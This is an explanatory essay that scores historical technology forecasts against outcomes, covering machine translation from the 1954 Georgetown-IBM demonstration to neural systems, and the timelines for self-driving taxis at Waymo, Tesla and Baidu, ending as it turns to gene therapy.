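On January 7, 1954, a computer at IBM's headquarters in New York translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English, one every six or seven seconds. The operator who punched the sentences onto cards knew no Russian. Léon Dostert, who ran Georgetown University's language institute, had organized the experiment with IBM. IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), describes a dictionary of 250 Russian words and six rules, which covered swapping the order of two words, choosing between two meanings, and leaving out or adding a word.

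In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the historian John Hutchins works through how the computer produced one of the English sentences that newspapers liked best: "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius."

1. It looked up each Russian word and split some of them into a stem and an ending. The second word, *ugla*, became *ugl-* and *-a*.
2. The stem *ugl-* had two English equivalents, "coal" and "angle", and a code number telling the program to check the next entry. The ending *-a* carried the number 222, which meant "take the second equivalent", so the program chose "angle". The ending *-ya* would have given "coal".
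3. The ending *-a* had a code of its own, which sent the program back to look for the number 23 in the entry before. It was not there, so the program printed "of" and moved it in front of the noun.
4. The verb had a single equivalent, "is determined", and the program copied it out.
5. The preposition *k* could mean "to" or "for". A number attached to the word for "radius" selected "to", and another number, attached to *k*, stopped the ending of "radius" from adding a second "to".

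The codes contained no grammar in the ordinary sense, and nothing in the program marked a word as a noun or a verb. Most of the sentences were about chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "X is produced from Y", so a longer dictionary would have let the program handle more sentences like them. The general sentences impressed the reporters most, but Hutchins shows that the codes behind them worked only for those sentences. None of the sixty sentences was a question or contained a negative or a subordinate clause. When Georgetown later set up a full research project, its staff studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

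In the press release, Dostert predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence", translation by computer in "important functional areas of several languages" "may well be an accomplished fact". The later of those dates was January 1959. His claim was narrower than its reputation. He said explicitly that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one, and he expected to begin with a separate dictionary for each technical field. The press was less careful. The Christian Science Monitor told its readers that within a few years machines would be translating all languages "with equal aplomb and dispatch".

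Dostert's claim about machine translation was still a "few breakthroughs away" claim, though he thought no more breakthroughs were needed. He considered feasibility "definitely established". He guessed that scientific and technical literature might need as many as a hundred rules, and he already had six. He also had a clear stake in the claim, since Hutchins thinks his main aim was to attract research money. The Central Intelligence Agency, whose director was a friend of his, soon gave Georgetown about $400,000 over three years and later nearly $1.5 million more.

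### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and logician, became the first person employed to study machine translation, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1951. By the end of the decade he thought his colleagues were misleading their sponsors. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) made his case with a short story about a boy, Little John, who looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The story includes the sentence "The box was in the pen."

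In Bar-Hillel's example, "The box was in the pen," the box is a toy box, and readers of English see at once that "pen" means a playpen. Bar-Hillel argued that grammar doesn't help, because the sentence has the same structure with either meaning. The surrounding words don't settle it either. A program that associated "pen" with "inkstand" would correctly choose the writing pen for "the pen was in the inkstand," but it would make the same choice, wrongly, for "the inkstand was in the pen." Readers choose correctly because they know that a toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen. No dictionary held this kind of knowledge, and Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer choose correctly.

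When Bar-Hillel put this to colleagues, they usually asked why nobody could simply give the machine the knowledge. He replied that the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical". The facts people know are in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People infer these facts when needed instead of storing them. He accepted that a machine might in principle do the same, but nobody had made a serious proposal for how.

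He did not think such sentences were common, and accepted that a whole scientific article might contain none. But he argued that as long as they sometimes turned up, a human editor would have to check the output. He also warned against judging progress by the share of the work already done. Suppose a twenty-word Russian sentence has tens of thousands of possible English versions and a program cuts them to about eighty. The remaining choices are the hard ones, and he expected them to take many times the effort already spent, even though the job looks nearly finished. Anthony Oettinger, a Harvard researcher who had worked on machine translation, broadly agreed with the critique (Oettinger 1963).

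Bar-Hillel saw a role for computers in translation. The argument is an appendix to his long survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), in which a section heading calls commercial, partly mechanized translation of high quality "attainable in the near future". That forecast also proved wrong.

### What ALPAC measured

In October 1963 the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, which funded most of the American research, asked for an outside review. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), whose members included Oettinger, first met in April 1964. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), defines machine translation strictly as producing useful text without any human editing. The committee found that nobody had yet translated general scientific text in this sense, and that nobody was about to.

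The best evidence was a reading test in which researchers gave people Russian papers in physics and the earth sciences in three forms: human translation, raw machine output, and machine output corrected by an editor. The table shows how much worse readers did with either machine version than with the human translation.

| | Accuracy | Speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
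| Physics, edited output | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, edited output | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

The output looks worse than these figures would lead a reader to expect. The committee printed four systems' translations of the same passage on space biology. Two listed "onion/bow" among the plants, because the Russian word *luk* means both and the program could not choose. Another translated "guinea pigs" as "the maritime piglets".

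Cost was the stronger objection. Machine translation with human editing cost the Air Force $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while contract translators cost $33. A government translation service charged $16 per 1,000 English words for work that experts rated higher. About 500 translators were registered as looking for work in Washington, and no employer there had a full-time vacancy on file. The partly mechanized translation that Bar-Hillel had thought was near was available six years later, but it cost more than human translation.

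The committee put government spending on machine translation at about $20 million over ten years. In *ALPAC*, Hutchins (1996) reviews its accounts and thinks $12–13 million is more accurate, because the total included computer equipment and unrelated linguistics. He also faults the committee for considering only the American government's need to read Russian, and for comparing working systems unfavorably with the hand-picked sentences of the 1954 demonstration.

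ALPAC saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". According to Hutchins, its report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years and made interest in the subject almost shameful. Nelson (1967), in *Science*, thought the report might give the field "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". But several projects, including those at Harvard and the University of Washington, had closed before the report came out, and the one at the University of Texas continued until 1975.

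Blaming ALPAC for the next decades of delay seems less justified than blaming Congress for the delays in fusion, as fusion researchers do. The methods that eventually worked needed millions of translated sentences in computer-readable form and machines fast enough to process them, and 1960s research grants could not have bought either. The most accurate forecast in ALPAC's report came from Victor Yngve, who led the work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would be feasible some day, but said it was "anybody's guess" when researchers would have the knowledge it required.

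### The breakthroughs

The first was statistical translation. In the late 1980s a group at IBM that included Peter Brown and Robert Mercer, who had come from speech recognition, stopped writing rules. They took the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French, and had a computer estimate from the paired sentences how often each word of one language corresponds to each word of the other. A second model, which needs only English text, estimates how likely a string of English words is. To translate a French sentence *f*, the program looks for the English sentence *e* that makes the product

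P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*)

as large as possible. The first factor rewards good English and the second rewards faithfulness to the French. The group published the method in 1990, and Google opened a free service built on the same principle in 2006.

In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google trained one neural network to read a sentence and compress it into a fixed-length list of numbers, and a second to write the translation from that list, one word at a time. Statistical systems had mostly stitched together short phrases, but in this system every word of the output could depend on the whole sentence. Words with similar uses also get similar numbers, so what the network learns about one carries over to others. The weakness was that a long sentence had to fit into the same space as a short one.

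Attention, which Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio proposed in the same year, removed that weakness. The network keeps a list of numbers for every word of the original. Before writing each new word, it gives every original word a weight and works from the weighted average of the lists. When it writes the English verb, for instance, most of the weight can go to the Russian verb, wherever that stands in the sentence. Google began moving its translation service to neural networks with attention in 2016. In 2017 Google researchers built the Transformer, which also uses attention to relate the words of a sentence to each other, and first tested it on translation. Hassabis uses the Transformer as his yardstick for a breakthrough.

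Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of ordinary text and now translate better than most specialized systems, might count as a fourth breakthrough. They could also be seen as Transformers with more data and computing power, which would leave the count at three. Even with hindsight, the number depends on what one calls a breakthrough.

### Scoring Dostert

| Milestone | Reached | Years after the forecast | Delay ratio |
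|---|---|---|---|
| A research center uses a Georgetown system (Euratom, Italy) | 1963 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Regular service in a limited field: Systran at the US Air Force | 1970 | 16 | 3.2 |
| Regular service in a limited field: Météo, Canadian weather forecasts | 1977 | 23 | 4.6 |
| Free general translation on the web: AltaVista's Babel Fish | December 1997 | nearly 44 | 8.8 |
| Quality near that of professional translators, for some languages | 2018 to 2024 | 64 to 70 | 12.8 to 14 |

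Dostert promised only "important functional areas", so the rows for Systran and Météo fit his words best. Systran translated Russian technical documents for Air Force analysts, who could tolerate rough English. Météo translated weather bulletins, which have a small vocabulary and very repetitive sentences, from English into French and needed little correction. But each covered only one pair of languages, and Dostert had said "several". The European Commission bought Systran in 1976 and had it working on several pairs by about 1980, which gives a ratio of roughly 5. A fair ratio for Dostert is therefore between 3 and 5, close to Simon's 4 for chess.

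None of the first four milestones needed any of the breakthroughs, although what newspaper readers thought Dostert had promised did need them. Systran used dictionaries and hand-written rules, as Dostert had expected, and Babel Fish was Systran on a web page. Systran's inventor, Peter Toma, had worked at Georgetown, and one of the four bad samples that ALPAC printed seems to have come from a precursor of his system. Dostert was right that effort on known methods would produce something useful, but his estimate of how much effort it would take was off by a factor of a few.

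### The parity dispute

In March 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores that bilingual judges, rating one sentence at a time, gave to machine and human translations. The sentences came from the 2017 test of the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where research groups translate the same texts and people evaluate the results.

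Two groups re-ran the comparison within months. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk asked professional translators to compare Microsoft's translations with human ones. The professionals had no significant preference when judging the accuracy of isolated sentences, but clearly preferred the human version when they saw whole articles. Many errors show up only across sentences, such as a name that changes spelling halfway through or a pronoun that refers to the wrong person. Antonio Toral and colleagues noticed that about half of the Chinese test sentences were translations from English, which made them simpler and easier to translate back. On text originally written in Chinese, the human translators were still ahead, and professional judges saw a wider gap than amateurs did.

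The replies were right about 2018, but not for long. In the 2024 WMT evaluation, the human translation was in the top group for seven of eleven language pairs, and at least one machine beat it in the other four (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Translation from English to Spanish was close to flawless. *REBEAL* (2026) ranks the human translations against the systems in several years of WMT data, and argues that the human ones are no longer the best and that automatic scoring methods fail to detect this.

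For the 2026 evaluation, the organizers planned to have people judge every system instead of using automatic scores to drop the weak ones (WMT, 2026). *In the Blind* (2026) reports 48 systems, 102,060 annotated items and 561,481 marked errors, about half of them major. That is more than five errors per item, but the count includes weak systems, so it doesn't show how common errors are in the best ones.

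*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an entry in a companion contest for automatic judges, gives a more direct comparison. Its AI judge ranked all the translations, including human ones. Translations that people had written from scratch came 13th on average, behind the leading AI models. Machine translations that people had then edited came first or second in every language pair they entered. One explanation is that polished translations are better than first drafts. Another is that an AI judge may give higher scores to text that stays close to the structure of the original, as edited machine output does, and lower scores to a human translator's freer choices. The rankings alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

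AI judges can also favor their own translations. In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent's Hunyuan Team (2026) scored some forty models and services on the WMT test texts, using two AI models as judges. A DeepSeek model came first with 92.6 out of 100, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol with 89.5, but that DeepSeek model was also one of the judges. Under a different judge, it fell just behind a model from Alibaba. The lead over the older commercial services is too large for such bias to explain. Microsoft Translator, for example, scored 66.5.

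Scores on test texts also somewhat overstate how good the systems are. In 5,000 samples of real-world text, Tencent found at least one accuracy problem in 56 percent of the translations from its previous model. The new one cut mistranslations by 43 percent, which would leave them in roughly a third. Human ratings are unreliable too. When ten annotators who had majored in English scored the same Chinese and English translations, their scores for a single translation typically differed by about 16 points out of 100. Asked in effect which of two translations was better, they agreed with the experts only 55 percent of the time, not much better than chance. If readers can't reliably tell which translation is better, it hardly matters which one scores higher. For news and similar text in widely used languages, the best systems now seem to be at about the level of ordinary professional work, though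 publishers of poetry or contracts have good reason to want better.

### Was Bar-Hillel right?

Bar-Hillel was right that choosing the correct sense of a word often takes knowledge of the world, and rule-based systems never had enough of it. A program built on Dostert's hundred rules would have failed on Bar-Hillel's example, "The box was in the pen." His weaker claim, that fully automatic, high-quality translation would not come in the foreseeable future, held for more than fifty years.

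Bar-Hillel's stronger claim, that no imaginable program could work out which kind of pen the box was in, was wrong. Today's language models correctly interpret it as a playpen, though the sentence is so famous that it was certainly in their training data. A fairer test is a set of puzzles that Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed in 2012. In one, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the machine has to identify what "it" refers to. Like Bar-Hillel's example, this depends on knowing about relative sizes. By 2019 neural networks were getting about 90 percent of the puzzles right.

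Bar-Hillel assumed that somebody would have to write the encyclopedia, but neural networks learn a good deal of it from text without anyone listing the facts. His survey also criticized the "overestimation of statistics" and rejected the mathematician Warren Weaver's 1949 suggestion that a machine could settle a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel called this a fallacy, because context only helps a reader who already understands the world. Machines have since learned enough about the world from the same sort of evidence, using vastly more text than either man had in mind.

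Bar-Hillel's argument about the chairs should have made him more cautious. If people get by with a finite memory and some ability to draw inferences, then a machine doesn't need an infinite store of facts, and he had shown only that nobody yet knew how to build such a machine. Bhabha had argued in 1955 that fusion power was coming, on the grounds that nobody knew of a reason it was impossible. Bar-Hillel made the opposite mistake and treated the lack of a known method as proof that there could be none.

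## Self-driving cars

Bar-Hillel warned that the last part of a job can take many times the effort of everything before it. His warning fits self-driving cars even better than it fits translation. Cars drove themselves through staged town traffic in 2007, but the public could not hire one with nobody at the wheel until 13 years later. As of December 2026, nobody can buy a car that can drive itself everywhere.

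### The races

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, offered prizes for driverless vehicles. In March 2004, 15 finalists competed for $1 million on a desert route from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. None finished, according to DARPA, and the best covered about seven miles. In October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's entry won in 6 hours and 53 minutes.

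The third race was held in November 2007 at a former air force base in Victorville, California. The vehicles had to merge, pass, park and cross intersections among other robots and human-driven cars, according to DARPA's page from the time. Of the 89 teams that applied, six finished, and the winning car, from Carnegie Mellon University, took just over four hours.

In less than four years, self-driving cars had gone from covering seven miles of desert to driving in town traffic. DARPA later described the finish as proof to the world that autonomous urban driving was possible. Chris Urmson, who had worked on Carnegie Mellon's cars, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the races had mainly taught him that it could be done. He was right, but the course had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, and each car had to drive safely for only one day.

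Google started its project in 2009, with several of the racers on the team. The team aimed to drive 100,000 miles autonomously on public roads, about ten times what anyone had done before, and 1,000 miles on especially interesting roads. It met both goals in about a year and a half. In a talk that VoiceTube transcribed, a speaker from the project says this "told us we actually had technology that could work".

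### The promises

The forecasts that followed can be scored against two milestones, a driverless taxi service inside a mapped area and a car that drives itself anywhere. These correspond to levels 4 and 5, the top two on the industry's scale of automation. A level 4 car needs no human driver within set limits, such as one district or fair weather, and a level 5 car has no such limits. As with chess, whether a forecast counts as correct can depend on which milestone is used. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has reviewed his own dated forecasts every New Year since 2018. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, recalls that "self-driving car" originally suggested a family car that would take its owner wherever they asked, and only later came to mean a taxi.

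In September 2012, California's governor visited Google to sign a law on testing self-driving cars. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said there that you could "count on one hand the number of years" before people would be able to experience the technology (Mountain View Voice, 2012), which means five years at most. He also predicted that the cars would be commercially available within a decade.

Google's project, renamed Waymo in 2016, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020, which gives Brin's five-year forecast a delay ratio of 1.6. Selected families in Phoenix had been riding with an employee at the wheel since 2017, which would make the forecast on time, but he presumably meant more than that. His ten-year forecast came true early, with a ratio of 0.8, if a taxi service counts, but it is overdue if he meant cars that people could buy.

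Urmson was running the project by 2015, when he gave the TED talk *How a driverless car sees the road* (Urmson). He said it was hard to say when the cars would arrive, but that his elder son, then 11, could get a driver's license in four and a half years and the team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen". This was a goal more than a forecast. That October, according to Fortune (2015), he "indicated a four-year time horizon" when a reporter asked when people would be able to buy such a car. But the article quotes him only about his son, by then 12, so the reporter may have worked out the four years from the son's age. Fortune added that most car executives expected to need a decade or more.

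Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, has made the boldest and most frequent forecasts. In December 2015 he told Fortune that Tesla would have complete autonomy in about two years. In 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he told investors that the company would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road the following year. None of this happened on time, and Tesla is still far from having a million driverless taxis.

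Ford made the most precise promise. In August 2016, it announced a "high-volume, fully autonomous" vehicle for ride sharing in 2021. According to a university server's copy of the company's website, the vehicle would have no steering wheel or pedals and would operate "within geo-fenced areas", meaning inside a mapped boundary (Ford). Durbin (2016) reported in *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* that sales to consumers would come later. Ford missed even the easier ride-sharing milestone, and it shut down its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022.

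General Motors told investors in November 2017 that it would launch driverless taxis in dense cities in 2019. Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, at first with a few dozen cars and only at night. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and Cruise was not entirely forthcoming about it, as Brooks recounts. General Motors suspended the service and then ended it in December 2024.

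| Forecast | Milestone | Horizon, far end | Reached | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, 2012 | the public can ride | 5 years | 2020, Phoenix area | 1.6 |
| Brin, 2012 | commercially available, as a taxi | 10 years | 2020, Phoenix area | 0.8 |
| Brin, 2012 | commercially available, as a car to buy | 10 years | open | at least 1.4 |
| Urmson, March 2015 | no need for a license in Silicon Valley | 4.5 years | November 2025, by taxi | 2.4 |
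| Urmson, October 2015 | a car to buy | 4 years | open | at least 2.8 |
| Musk, 2015 | complete autonomy | 2 years | open | at least 5.5 |
| Musk, 2019 | a million robotaxis | 1.7 years | open | at least 4.5 |
| Ford, 2016 | taxis without steering wheels, in volume | 5.4 years | abandoned | at least 1.9 |
| General Motors, 2017 | driverless taxis in dense cities | 2.1 years | June 2022, on a small scale | 2.2 |

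The ratios for self-driving taxis in a mapped area are mostly around 2, and no forecast of a car that could drive anywhere has been met yet.

Fusion researchers could blame Congress for their delays, but a lack of money did not hold back self-driving cars. General Motors alone spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. None of these speakers said that a discovery was missing, but one came within weeks of Brin's forecast, when a neural network beat all its rivals in a contest to recognize objects in photographs. Brooks describes how such networks "unexpectedly crushed" other approaches to computer vision, and Waymo's cars now rely on them to recognize what is on the road. Even with this breakthrough, which Brin had not counted on, self-driving cars took longer than the five years he forecast.

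Brooks also tracks 20 forecasts that car and technology executives made around 2017. By the end of 2025, 18 had come due, and none had come true on time. He adds that none has come true since, but this stronger claim probably depends on his view that a taxi with remote human helpers is not really driverless.

### Rare situations

Most driving is routine, and by 2012 Google's cars handled the routine part well. The obstacle was the huge variety of rare events. Urmson's example was a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck in circles on a road in Mountain View, California. The car slowed and got past safely, but no driver's handbook covers this, and an engineer could not have listed it in advance.

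Urmson also gives figures in his talk that show why this is so hard. American drivers make a mistake that leads to an accident about once every 100,000 miles. A self-driving system makes about 1,000 decisions per mile, so to match a human driver it has to get through about 100 million decisions between accidents. A system that makes 99.9 percent of its decisions correctly makes about one mistake per mile.

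That comparison is somewhat unfair to the machine, because most wrong decisions do no harm, and decisions a tenth of a second apart are hardly separate events. It is fairer to count the miles on which nothing goes wrong:

| Miles without a failure | Average distance between failures | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1,000 miles | about a month of driving for an average American |
| 99.99% | 10,000 miles | most of a year |
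| 99.999% | 100,000 miles | Urmson's figure for human accidents |
| 99.999999% | 100 million miles | roughly one death on American roads |

A car in the top row would impress almost anyone, because a visitor could ride in it for a week and see nothing go wrong. But it would fail about once a month, and its owner would have to be watching the road when it did.

People do not keep watching the road when a car drives itself. In 2013 Google lent cars to 100 of its employees, gave them two hours of training and told them to pay attention. While travelling at 65 miles per hour, one man turned around to get a laptop and cable from the back seat so he could charge his phone. Urmson concluded that drivers become less reliable as the technology improves, so a car that is nearly good enough can be more dangerous than one that obviously isn't. Google therefore stopped trying to improve driver assistance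 gradually and aimed to remove the driver altogether, which meant it could not sell the 99.9 percent version while it worked on the rest.

Showing that a car is safe takes a great many miles too. If accidents happen at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is

e^(−*rn*)

This falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3. So a fleet must drive three times the average human distance between accidents, without having any, before an observer can be 95 percent confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. That is 300,000 miles for ordinary accidents, using Urmson's figure, and about 300 million miles for deaths, or more if the fleet has even one death.

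MPR News' *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill* (2012) reported that, by Google's own account, its cars had driven just over 300,000 miles without an accident by September 2012. That would have been just enough to judge the rate of ordinary accidents if people hadn't been sitting in the cars ready to take over. At the same pace, about 100,000 miles a year, the fleet would have needed 3,000 years to drive enough miles to judge the rate of deaths.

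The same arithmetic explains why progress slowed. Engineers have to find failures before they can fix them, and each additional 9 in the table means driving about ten times as far to find one. Each fix also helps less than the last, because the remaining failures have little in common. For example, a rule for dark traffic lights doesn't help a car deal with ducks. Simulators help, and Google was already running three million simulated miles a day in 2015, but they work best on situations that a car has encountered or an engineer has imagined.

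Urmson used the hundred-million figure to argue that driver assistance would never grow into self-driving. He compared the gap between them to the gap between his running speed and the speed of light. The argument is strong, but his own system had to close much of the same gap, and a few minutes later he set a timeline of four and a half years for it.

### Waymo

In late 2020 Waymo was offering the public rides in cars with nobody in the driver's seat, Lex Fridman says in his podcast interview *Dmitri Dolgov*, with Waymo's technical chief. A taxi service in a mapped area therefore came 11 years after Google began work on self-driving cars and 13 years after the last race. Waymo's cars completed their first million miles without a human driver in early 2023, with two collisions serious enough to report to the police, according to Waymo (2023). By the end of June 2026 they had driven over 270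 million such miles and were adding about 50 million every three months.

Waymo's robotaxi service covered 14 American cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg's city-by-city estimates add up to more than 3,600 cars, a third of them around San Francisco (listed in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*). Anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa has been able to hail one since October (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). That month the company also added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). California's regulator counted 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week. Nearly half of the miles had no passenger, which matters for profit but not for the forecasts (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California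 Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

The safety record is good. Waymo reports that over the 270 million miles, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 instead of about 1,025. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction is 95 percent.

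This last figure rests on very few crashes. In the data up to March 2026, Waymo counted 47 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, a 94 percent reduction. That implies about three crashes for Waymo's cars and about 50 for human drivers. By chance, Waymo could easily have had one or eight instead of three. But even eight would be an 84 percent reduction, so the conclusion seems safe.

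Waymo compiled these figures and has a stake in them, but it reports its crashes to federal authorities, and the research, part of it done with the insurer Swiss Re, has passed peer review, according to Quartz (2026). Quartz also reports a stronger objection, that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has already mapped, so the record does not show how they would do elsewhere. The record also cannot yet settle the question of deaths separately. The cars have driven close to 300 million miles, but the test requires a record with no deaths, and a few people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars, including some in which another vehicle hit a Waymo.

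Rare situations still cause trouble. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, so waiting cars blocked intersections. Waymo had planned for a single dark signal but not for thousands at once. Brooks (2026) reports in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that the company pulled its cars back from freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

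Brooks argues that the service falls short of level 4 because it relies on remote workers. Companies do not publish how often the cars ask for help, but he says people believe it happens every few miles. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open. He is right that this help costs money and that the companies should disclose it. But the industry's standard allows remote staff to advise a level 4 car, provided the car does the driving itself. Passengers who ride with nobody in the front seat are getting roughly what Brin described.

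### Tesla and Baidu

Tesla's taxi service started in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in the front passenger seat. That October, Musk said it would grow to 500 cars there by the end of the year. By November he was talking of doubling the fleet, which would have meant about 60 cars. He also wanted the service to open in six more cities by the end of the year, but Brooks recorded that it opened in none of them.

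The service has grown much faster since then. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without supervisors in August 2026. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reported that Tesla's total unsupervised mileage rose from 380,000 miles in late July to over a million by early September. During one week in October, Tesla drove more miles in Austin than Waymo did, and Musk declared victory. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) noted that Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles nationally.

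Tesla now also runs the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. In late November, 1,107 of them were registered in Texas, though riders had logged only 518 (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). On December 2 the company announced ten million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not tell whether the total included supervised driving. Even if it did not, ten million miles would be too few to judge how often the worst crashes happen. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have had only about two crashes with a serious injury over that distance, so having none would prove little.

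Musk used to say that Tesla's cars would soon drive anywhere, without the mapped boundaries that Waymo uses, but for now Tesla's taxis have boundaries too. In October Tesla redrew its Houston area in the shape of a rocket and had 34 cars to cover it (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*). Tesla also said that it might sell Cybercabs to private customers before the end of the year, but buyers would not be able to use them, according to Dow (2026) in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*. Tesla now has a taxi that works in a mapped area, about six years after Waymo did. No company has a car that drives itself anywhere, and Brooks wrote in January 2026 that none was even claiming to have a level 5 car.

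The Chinese technology company Baidu runs a driverless taxi service called Apollo Go. By October 2026 it was operating or testing in 30 cities and had driven more than 390 million kilometers (about 240 million miles), according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on Baidu's results. It offers rides with no staff on board in Shenzhen and Dubai, among other places, and is testing in London. In the third quarter it covered about 34 million kilometers (21 million miles), well under half of Waymo's recent pace. These totals count all autonomous driving and may include trips with a safety driver. In November Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said Apollo Go was about ten times as safe as human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). The margin he claimed is bigger than the one Waymo reports for injury crashes, but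 it is hard to evaluate without data as detailed as Waymo's. Two other Chinese companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, also run driverless taxis.

### A skeptic's forecasts

Brooks published his forecasts on January 1, 2018, when executives were promising driverless cars within two or three years. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year.

| Forecast by Brooks | No earlier than | What happened | Verdict |
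|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major American city, with fixed stops | 2021 | Waymo, Phoenix area, October 2020 | wrong by a few months |
| Similar taxis in 10 major cities | 2025 | Waymo, 2026 | right |
| Similar taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | 14 cities by September 2026 | almost certainly right |
| Taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in a limited area | 2032 | Waymo, San Francisco, 2024 | wrong by about eight years |
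| Taxis on every street of Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | not yet | open |

Brooks did far better than the executives, but his forecast about cars picking up and dropping off anywhere was badly wrong. He said it would take at least 14 years and it took six and a half, so he was too pessimistic by a factor of about 2, roughly as far off as General Motors and Urmson were in the other direction. He concedes that the San Francisco service "looks and feels like" what he had described, but he won't call it a miss because remote workers help the cars. In his mid-2026 update he relaxed the condition about remote help for his forecast about 50 cities, which made it easier to prove him wrong. Waymo would have to more than triple its cities in 2027 to do that, and he doubts that it will.

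Other skeptics also concluded too soon that they had been right. The Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars* (January 2024) said that events had validated the skeptics when the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. But California had suspended only Cruise. Waymo kept driving and opened its San Francisco service to everyone that June.

Brooks's more recent judgments have also been less reliable. In January 2026 he wrote that the only American companies that mattered were Waymo and Amazon's Zoox, which was giving free rides in small areas of two cities. He thought Tesla was "years away from any realistic deployment" of a taxi without a steering wheel. By the end of the year, Tesla's Cybercabs were operating in Austin and Dallas, and the company had announced a Miami start date of December 10.

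The wording of his forecasts also makes his record look better. A forecast of "no earlier than 2021" is correct whether the event happens in 2021, in 2060 or never. For example, his forecast that no freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021 counts as fully correct, although nobody has built one since. Only one of his forecasts about driverless cars also has a deadline. He expected a major city to ban human drivers from a sizable area by 2031, and he now thinks that forecast is in "grave danger".

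## Gene therapy and the HIV vaccine

Waymo's engineers could find a failure, fix it and send the car out again within days. Medical researchers work more slowly, because they have to test on people and some failures take years to appear. In the 1980s, gene therapy and a vaccine against HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, both looked close. Gene therapy reached the European market 22 years after the first approved trial and still helps only small groups of patients. There is still no HIV vaccine, though a drug now does part of what officials expected the vaccine to do.

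### How gene therapy works

Many inherited diseases come from a single faulty gene. Gene therapy gives the patient's cells a working copy of that gene. The first approved trial was for ADA deficiency, in which children have no working gene for the enzyme adenosine deaminase. Without the enzyme, toxic waste builds up and kills the white blood cells that fight infection.

1. Researchers copy the working gene and attach a stretch of DNA that switches it on.
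2. They load it into a carrier, usually a virus, since viruses are good at getting into cells. First they remove the genes that the virus needs in order to multiply.
3. Doctors either take cells out of the patient, mix them with the carrier and put them back, or inject the carrier into the body. The carrier latches on to a protein on the cell's surface and releases the gene inside.
4. The gene has to reach the cell's nucleus and go on making the right amount of protein for years. A retrovirus splices it into the cell's own chromosomes, so every descendant of the cell inherits it. An adenovirus, from a family that causes colds, leaves it loose in the nucleus, and cells lose it as they divide.

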